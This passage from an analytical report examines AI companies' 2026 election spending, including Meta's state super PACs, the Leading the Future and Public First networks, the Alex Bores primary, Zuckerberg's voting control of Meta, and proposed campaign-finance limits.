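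The experiment measured meetings, not votes, and its donors had given directly to campaigns, which Meta's committees did not do. Meta also had lobbyists and data centers in several of these states, so many legislators would have met with the company even if it had spent nothing on their races.

Companies seem to direct money toward legislators who control the agenda. In *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (2018), Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall followed state legislators as they gained and lost committee posts. They found that interest groups gave a legislator more when he or she gained power over which bills moved forward. Meta's support for the chairs of the Texas House committees on taxes and water fits this pattern, though that support lost much of its value when Democrats won the chamber.

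### Fear of becoming a target

Super PACs can also influence legislators they never spend money against. A legislator who sees a bill's sponsor lose after a barrage of attack ads may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said these strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

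This kind of deterrence is hard to measure because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. Researchers can look at what legislators do after a large spender arrives, but legislators may drop a bill for many reasons. The available examples mostly suggest that legislators' fear of such spending has limits. For example, Illinois legislators taxed social media companies two months after the primaries in which Meta spent money.

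In Utah, the White House pressed Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop a bill that would have required AI companies to be more open about safety. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his June primary for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But legislators willing to fight the industry in public are the least likely to be deterred, and more cautious legislators are harder to find.

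### The model set by Fairshake

In 2024, the crypto industry used the super PAC Fairshake to both reward and threaten politicians. Its donors included Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who favored strict crypto rules, and spent smaller amounts supporting friendly candidates in both parties. Its advertisements rarely mentioned crypto.

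About $10 million went toward defeating Representative Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and some $40 million toward defeating Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Both lost. White recalls that Fairshake said Brown would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts," and that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which gave the crypto industry a federal legal framework for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar.

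Fairshake's part in Porter's and Brown's defeats is uncertain. Porter trailed Adam Schiff, who was also helping to elevate a Republican opponent, and Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Donald Trump won by 11 points. Still, legislators who thought Fairshake might have beaten Brown had a reason to avoid a fight with the industry.

Brown ran again in 2026 and won, despite the $64 million that crypto super PACs spent against him. Fairshake had taken credit for his earlier defeat, though it may not have caused it. White argues that legislators now have much less reason to fear Fairshake.

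Meta copied the tactics of supporting both parties and advertising about other subjects, but mostly did not threaten opponents. In Texas and Illinois its committees promoted friendly candidates and did not attack their rivals. That approach wins allies and makes few enemies, but it also gives legislators who dislike Meta's agenda less to fear. Forgoing attacks may not have lost Meta's candidates many votes. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, describes 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly during the 2016 presidential campaign. Attack and promotional advertisements had similarly small effects, and on average an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

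In California, Meta came closer to Fairshake's methods by helping to fund the groups that attacked Pulido's opponent, Ada Briceño. However, Wolffe's figures do not show which donors paid for the attacks.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Two other networks of AI super PACs focused mainly on congressional races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and favors stronger safeguards.

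| | Meta's four committees | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donors | Meta alone | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Money | $65 million transferred, $25 million refunded | $140 million planned, including its nonprofit | More than $80 million raised |
| Main focus | State offices | Congress | Congress |
| State AI laws | Wants fewer and lighter ones | Wants a national framework instead | Opposes a federal freeze without strong federal rules |
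| Attacks on candidates | None known in Texas or Illinois | Yes | Yes |

Andreessen and Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and the Brockmans together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Leading the Future therefore shares a major source of money with Fairshake. Dustin Duong, a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, found that the two groups also spent money on some of the same races.

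Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network. Accounts differ on how much of this money could be spent on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, but Matt Brown of the Associated Press describes one of the network's super PACs as funded by Anthropic. Even a restricted gift can help pay for campaigns if it covers the nonprofit's other costs and frees up the rest of its money.

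Like Meta, Leading the Future usually advertised on subjects other than AI. Its Republican committee spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Texas candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior." The advertisement came closest to discussing AI when it mentioned his support for investing in technology to "defeat China," The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober won the nomination.

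By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to a CNBC analysis that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. Both networks could have excellent records because they mostly entered different races and chose likely winners. Leading the Future did better with Republicans than with Democrats and spent $1.1 million on two Georgia Republicans running for safe seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*.

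Its one defeat was in the Illinois congressional primaries on March 17. Its Democratic committee, Think Big, spent $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won, and $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, so 44 percent of the money went to the winner. Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy, had spent about $1 million against Jackson.

Neither side deserves much credit for those results. A committee linked to the pro-Israel group AIPAC spent nearly $4.4 million supporting Donna Miller, who won Jackson's race, and another spent $3.9 million supporting Bean, IPM Newsroom reported. Jackson had also pleaded guilty to fraud in 2013. The crypto super PAC Fairshake fared worse, spending about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a House race, both of whom won.

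### The Alex Bores primary

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and warned in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." AI-focused groups that favor regulation spent nearly $19 million supporting him, including $13 million from Jobs and Democracy, according to Jenkins.

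Bores finished second in the June primary to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote. Under the scoring rule in Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*, Leading the Future, which had spent $8 million, succeeded because the candidate it opposed lost. But Lasher also supported regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on data centers, and on election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

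The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks brought Bores national attention, but Calvin's explanation doesn't account for the $19 million in support for Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent. Lasher, who had been the favorite, also had help from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

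It is therefore unclear what other legislators should conclude from Bores's loss. He sponsored a strict AI bill, but he nearly won a seat in Congress, and the winner supported the same bill. State legislators without rich allies might still be wary of sponsoring such a bill, because Bores had other AI money on his side and most of them would not.

### The retreat before November

After the primaries, both networks spent much less on close races. Sledge compared federal campaign filings with independent race ratings in late October and found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, for or against Bores.

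Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." A CNN poll cited in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) supports him. By September, more than 75 percent of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and seven in ten opposed data centers in their communities.

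The unspent money is better evidence of a retreat than the 5 percent figure, because both networks had preferred safe seats from the start and the Bores race inflated their primary spending. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million on hand. Meta had taken back $25 million over the summer, so the largest state and federal campaigns for lighter regulation both spent far less than they could have.

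Leading the Future's candidate lost the competitive November race on which the network spent the most. Its Republican committee and a super PAC that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million over the cycle to support Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent. The network also spent $590,000 supporting Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican who lost his House race.

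Candidates backed by Public First lost too. It spent $857,000 on Scott Singer, a Florida Republican who lost to Representative Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat Leading the Future supported. But in Colorado, Public First opposed Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, who lost to Manny Rutinel. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, Stan noted, so the results are hard to read as a judgment on one side's view of regulation.

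A simpler explanation is that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh. A swing toward Democrats would therefore have hurt the groups' record even if no voter had cared about AI. But in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes part of the swing to voters' anger over data centers.

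Evidence supports both explanations. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that November, which shows that the anger was real when they could vote on them directly. But when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues earlier in the year, AI ranked only 29th in importance. Data centers may have mattered to voters mostly because of electricity bills, an issue on which Republicans were already vulnerable as the party in power.

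In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

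## Objections to the spending and the replies

Many of Meta's critics objected to the spending before anyone had voted, and most of their objections would still apply even if the money didn't change the result of any election.

### A company choosing its own regulators

When the *Times* reported the $65 million budget, Reed Showalter, a Democrat running for Congress in Illinois, wrote, "We can't afford more corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech." He wanted representatives who would "take an honest look at AI and regulate it accordingly," according to Common Dreams (2026). Meta's committees were not working on congressional races like his.

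The Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) lists 17 political committees under the heading "Buy the Politicians. Control the Future of AI." Sacha Haworth, who runs the group, said the companies were spending "because they want to write the rules in their favor," Jenkins reported. In the spring she called their agenda "wildly unpopular" and said they hoped "to convince lawmakers to side with them over their constituents," according to the group's newsletter.

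In a CalMatters story that Route Fifty (2026) also published, Catherine Bracy, founder of the nonprofit TechEquity, asked why technology companies "have to spend so much money." TechEquity, which favors AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy in 2025, while Meta spent about 150 times as much on California politics.

Public Citizen makes a similar case about Washington. In a report on technology companies' ties to the Trump administration, it counted $653 million in political donations, and the Tech Oversight Project called the relationship "as pay-to-play as it gets." That total combines donations from the biggest technology companies, so it is weak evidence about Meta's state committees.

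The industry replies that it is advocating for itself like any other interest group, Johnson and Kimelman reported. Much evidence supports this. Unions spend money to elect the legislators who write labor law, and in Andrae Gonzales's Assembly race they nearly matched California Leads' spending at first. The utility PG&E helped pay for the attacks on Tom Steyer in the California governor's race. Because the governor appoints the commissioners who set PG&E's rates, the company was arguably closer than Meta to choosing its own regulator.

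Meta's spending was more unusual for its size. According to the Tech Oversight Project, the whole oil and gas industry spent $34 million on California politics in 2025, only slightly more than Meta spent alone.

Defenders can point out that the Supreme Court treats independent spending as protected speech, and that a candidate with Meta's support still has to persuade voters. Critics can accept that the spending is legal and still think the law should change.

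Meta says it wants "a voice in public policy discussions" that affect its business, and that it makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return." None of these critics has pointed to a candidate who promised Meta a vote, but they object mostly to influence, which doesn't require a promise. In August 2025, for example, Meta gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 incumbent legislators from both parties, according to Route Fifty. The Legislature was then finishing that year's AI bills.

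### Advertisements about other subjects

Adu, the Issue One intern, argues that voters are "outspent race after race on issues they often don't even see clearly presented." She says the companies use national security, immigration and the economy as political cover. Her examples come from Leading the Future, not Meta.

The best evidence for her argument is the Tech Oversight Project's advertisement library, *Elections 2026* (2026). Most of its more than 175 advertisements did not discuss AI. Jenkins did not report a separate figure for Meta's committees, but the Meta advertisements that reporters have described, such as those for Kelly Hancock in Texas, fit the pattern.

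Campaigns of every kind, including those for stricter AI rules, advertise on the subjects voters care about most. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, acknowledged to NBC News that AI is not every voter's top concern. He said voters were worried about the cost of living and corruption, which his group considered "inseparable from AI." Public First's committees also have names that don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune cited two, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, as examples of generic names.

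Meta's defenders can also argue that the law requires its committees to disclose their donor. This defense is much weaker in South Dakota, where voters would have had trouble connecting Forge the Future to Meta.

An advertisement can be more persuasive when viewers don't recognize its sponsor's name. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), the political scientists Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler showed participants an attack advertisement from either a candidate or an unknown group. The group's advertisements were more effective, but telling participants about its donors reduced that advantage. Meta's committees mostly ran positive advertisements, so the result may not fully apply to them.

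Even full disclosure would not fully answer Adu's complaint. A voter who learns that Meta paid for an advertisement about taxes still doesn't know what the candidate thinks about AI. Reporters covering the spending in Texas cited no statement on AI from any of the candidates Meta backed there. If those candidates vote on an AI bill in 2027, they can't claim that voters approved their position on it.

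### Zuckerberg's votes and the shareholders' money

Gizmodo quoted Tina Nguyen of The Verge, who wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had "essentially created his own personal California super PAC." Gizmodo added that most PACs at least pretend to work for an entire industry or a set of values. UCLA law professor Rick Hasen was concerned that Meta could gain an advantage over its competitors by turning corporate wealth into political power, according to The Decoder's *Meta forms super PAC in California to push AI policies*.

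Zuckerberg controls Meta through its two classes of stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. On April 1, 2026, Meta had 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026). Zuckerberg controlled 99.8 percent of the Class B shares, which gave him 60.8 percent of all votes. Dina (2026) reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* that he had 60.6 percent by late October.

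Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta, much less than his share of the votes, according to Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*. Other shareholders therefore bore about $35 million of the $40 million that Meta's committees kept, and he bore about $5 million.

One objection is that a company might spend its shareholders' money on politics they dislike. The Supreme Court's majority in *Citizens United* answered that shareholders could correct abuses "through the procedures of corporate democracy." That remedy is of little use at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

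Meta's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals at the annual meeting on May 27, 2026. None concerned political spending, and all ten failed, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Meta does not report Zuckerberg's votes separately, so the last column of the table estimates support among other shareholders by assuming that he voted all his shares against each proposal, as the board recommended. Both columns exclude abstentions.

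| Shareholder proposal | Support, all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 26% | 85% |
| Publish voting results for each class of stock | 20% | 65% |
| Report on how AI chatbots handle personal data | 7% | 21% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

If that assumption is right, Zuckerberg's votes alone defeated the first two proposals, while the other two would have failed without them. Railpen, a British pension investor, supported publishing the results by share class. It said similar resolutions had failed largely because of concentrated voting power, and that investors could not properly judge what other shareholders wanted.

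An earlier proposal asked Meta to report its lobbying payments and how it decided on them. It won 20.6 percent of the vote, according to *Lobbying Expenditures Disclosure at FACEBOOK, INC*, a page from PRI, an investor network that tracks such proposals. If Zuckerberg also controlled a majority of the votes then, and opposed the proposal, at least two in five of the other votes were in favor.

Supporters of a similar proposal, which they later withdrew, complained that Meta did not itemize its lobbying payments to the 178 trade associations and nonprofits listed on its website, whereas Microsoft, Cisco and PayPal disclosed such amounts. The proposal's text is in PRI's *Report on Lobbying Expenditures Disclosure at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

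Meta is relatively open about its super PACs and publishes its contributions to 527 organizations twice a year. Some disclosure of this kind is common among large companies. In 2025, 391 companies in the S&P 500 disclosed or prohibited at least one kind of political spending, up from 243 in 2015, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season*.

Meta's board defends the two classes of stock by saying they let managers focus on the long term. Investors also know when they buy Class A shares that Zuckerberg will outvote them. The $65 million was about 0.03 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, and if lighter regulation raises the company's profits, the other shareholders will get about 87 percent of the benefit. But shareholders who dislike Meta's political spending have to sell their shares, while workers who decline to join a union can refuse to pay for its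 politics.

The objection is more serious where Zuckerberg's interests differ from the company's, as they did over the wealth tax on California's November ballot. The tax could have cost him $12 billion, according to Gioino, and other shareholders would not have had to pay it. Meta supported Xavier Becerra against Steyer, who favored the tax. But Steyer also planned to tax AI, which gave the company its own reason to oppose him, so the spending for Becerra doesn't show whether Meta put Zuckerberg's interests ahead of its own.

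Meta's response to the tax shows more clearly how much power Zuckerberg has. In October 2026 the board approved a plan to give every shareholder one new non-voting Class C share for each share they owned. According to Dina, Zuckerberg could then sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once and keep his majority of the votes. Meta's *Information Statement* (2026) reports that seven holding companies with 56.1 percent of the votes approved the plan in writing, so other shareholders' votes were not needed.

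Two pension and benefit funds and two individual investors sued on October 27 to stop the plan. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the three directors who negotiated it, and that one of them, Tony Xu, had given at least $2 million to a committee fighting the tax. Meta says the three were independent and recommended the plan unanimously. The suit does not concern the super PACs, but it is relevant to Meta's assurance that independent directors oversee its political giving, because the plaintiffs dispute the independence of some of those directors.

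### Parents, app stores and child safety

Haworth also said that millions of dollars in advertisements could not "whitewash Google and Meta's track record of endangering children and teens." Critics such as Adu think the companies want to escape responsibility for that record. If they are right, Meta's promise to put parents "in charge" is a way to make weaker rules sound protective.

In the spring of 2026, more than 70 families went to the Capitol to oppose federal preemption of state laws, according to the Tech Oversight Project. Lori Schott, a Colorado mother who blames social media for her daughter's suicide, asked for "no more loopholes, no more preemption, and no more excuses." Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after sexual conversations with an AI chatbot, had campaigned for protections in Colorado and feared that preemption would undo that work. The families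 were speaking about Congress, but Meta's state committees could also affect whether such state laws pass.

Meta supports some child-safety rules, including its own app store proposal and a California law that requires devices to send a child's age range to apps. It also points to its Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact teenagers and what they see. But it also wants to preserve Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post.

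Meta's position on other state laws is harder to establish because trade groups do much of the lobbying. Meta lists TechNet and NetChoice among its associations. TechNet opposed the Illinois limits on children's feeds, and NetChoice sued in 2024 to block a California law that requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor a personalized feed.

Membership in a trade group does not reliably show what a company supports. Meta belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which sued in 2025 to block Texas's app store law, even though Meta wants laws of that kind. Apple and Google are also members. Meta says it does not always agree with the organizations it joins.

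Checking ages at the app store is convenient for parents, and fewer companies would have to collect documents proving a child's age. The California law can also increase Meta's obligations. Once an app receives a child's age range, the law treats the developer as knowing it, so Meta would find it harder to claim that it thought a 12-year-old was an adult.

But app store age checks mainly determine which children can use an app, while the laws on feeds, notifications and chatbots change how the app works once they are using it. The Los Angeles jury found Meta liable for an addictive design, and an age check at the app store would leave that design in place. The California feed law would also let parents decide whether a child gets a personalized feed. If Meta agrees with NetChoice's lawsuit, it opposes having to get the kind of parental approval it wants Apple and Google to obtain.

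Investors have asked Meta to take more responsibility itself. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) argued for the executive pay proposal that failed in May. Support was low even among shareholders other than Zuckerberg, which suggests that investors also disagree with each other.

### Polls on AI and political money

A TechEquity poll found that 81 percent of California Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans supported strong state AI regulations, according to the Tech Oversight Project's newsletter. The newsletter did not give the sample size or the exact question, and TechEquity campaigns for such rules. The word "strong" may have made the idea sound more attractive. The small gap between the parties is probably more informative than either percentage.

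In a *Wall Street Journal* poll, 56 percent of voters considered data centers a key issue in choosing whom to support for Congress, according to In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of the progressive group Make the Road Action, who wrote the article, also report their own survey of voters in northeastern Pennsylvania, in which more than 77 percent were worried about the growth of data centers. The region is becoming a hub for data center construction, so the result can't be generalized to the whole country.

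Blue Rose Research asked a different question and found that AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. That seems to conflict with these figures, but people may readily call data centers important when a pollster asks about them and still care more about many other things. This would help explain how voters can favor regulation while candidates of both parties campaign on the cost of living.

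None of these results measures opinion about AI companies' political spending. On political money in general, Pew Research Center found in a July 2023 survey of 8,480 adults that 72 percent favored limits on how much individuals and organizations could spend on campaigns, and 80 percent thought large donors had too much influence over members of Congress. The majority in *Citizens United* predicted that the appearance of influence or access would not cause voters to lose faith in democracy. Pew's results don't disprove that prediction, but they show that most Americans disagree with the policy it helped to justify.

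### Proposed limits

Candidates can reject this support without any change in the law. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups asked Democratic members of Congress to refuse an endorsement from Leading the Future (Tech Oversight Project, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, 2026). Adu also wants politicians to treat technology money as "toxic."

A candidate can return a donation but can't make a super PAC stop advertising. Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren found a partial solution in their 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts. Each pledged to give a charity half the cost of any outside ad that helped his or her campaign, and most outside groups stayed off television. Such a pledge works only if both candidates agree to it, and a candidate with a rich ally has little reason to agree.

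Better disclosure would help voters connect an advertisement to Meta. A law that Arizona voters approved in 2022 requires large spenders on campaign advertising to disclose the original source of their money. With a similar law, South Dakota voters could have learned who was paying for Forge the Future's mailers, though the law would not have limited the amount spent.

Shareholders could also vote on political spending. British companies generally need their shareholders' approval to make political donations of more than £5,000 a year, and members of Congress have proposed a similar requirement for American companies. At Meta, an ordinary vote would change nothing, because Zuckerberg could approve the spending himself. Owners of Class A shares would need a separate vote to be able to block it.

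In 2024 nearly three-quarters of Maine voters approved a $5,000 annual cap on contributions to super PACs. A cap that size would limit Meta to less than one-thousandth of what it gave META California. A federal judge blocked the cap in July 2025, and its supporters appealed. They argue that *SpeechNow*, the appeals court ruling that let super PACs take unlimited contributions, was wrong and that the Supreme Court has never endorsed it.

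In 2025, the Transparent Election Initiative, a Montana group, proposed that the state stop giving corporations the power to spend money on elections. The proposal relies on states' authority to create corporations and decide what powers they have. Courts would have to decide whether withholding that power is any different from the bans that *Citizens United* struck down. A constitutional amendment, which Public Citizen favors, would remove the doubt, but it would normally need a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and the approval of 38 states.
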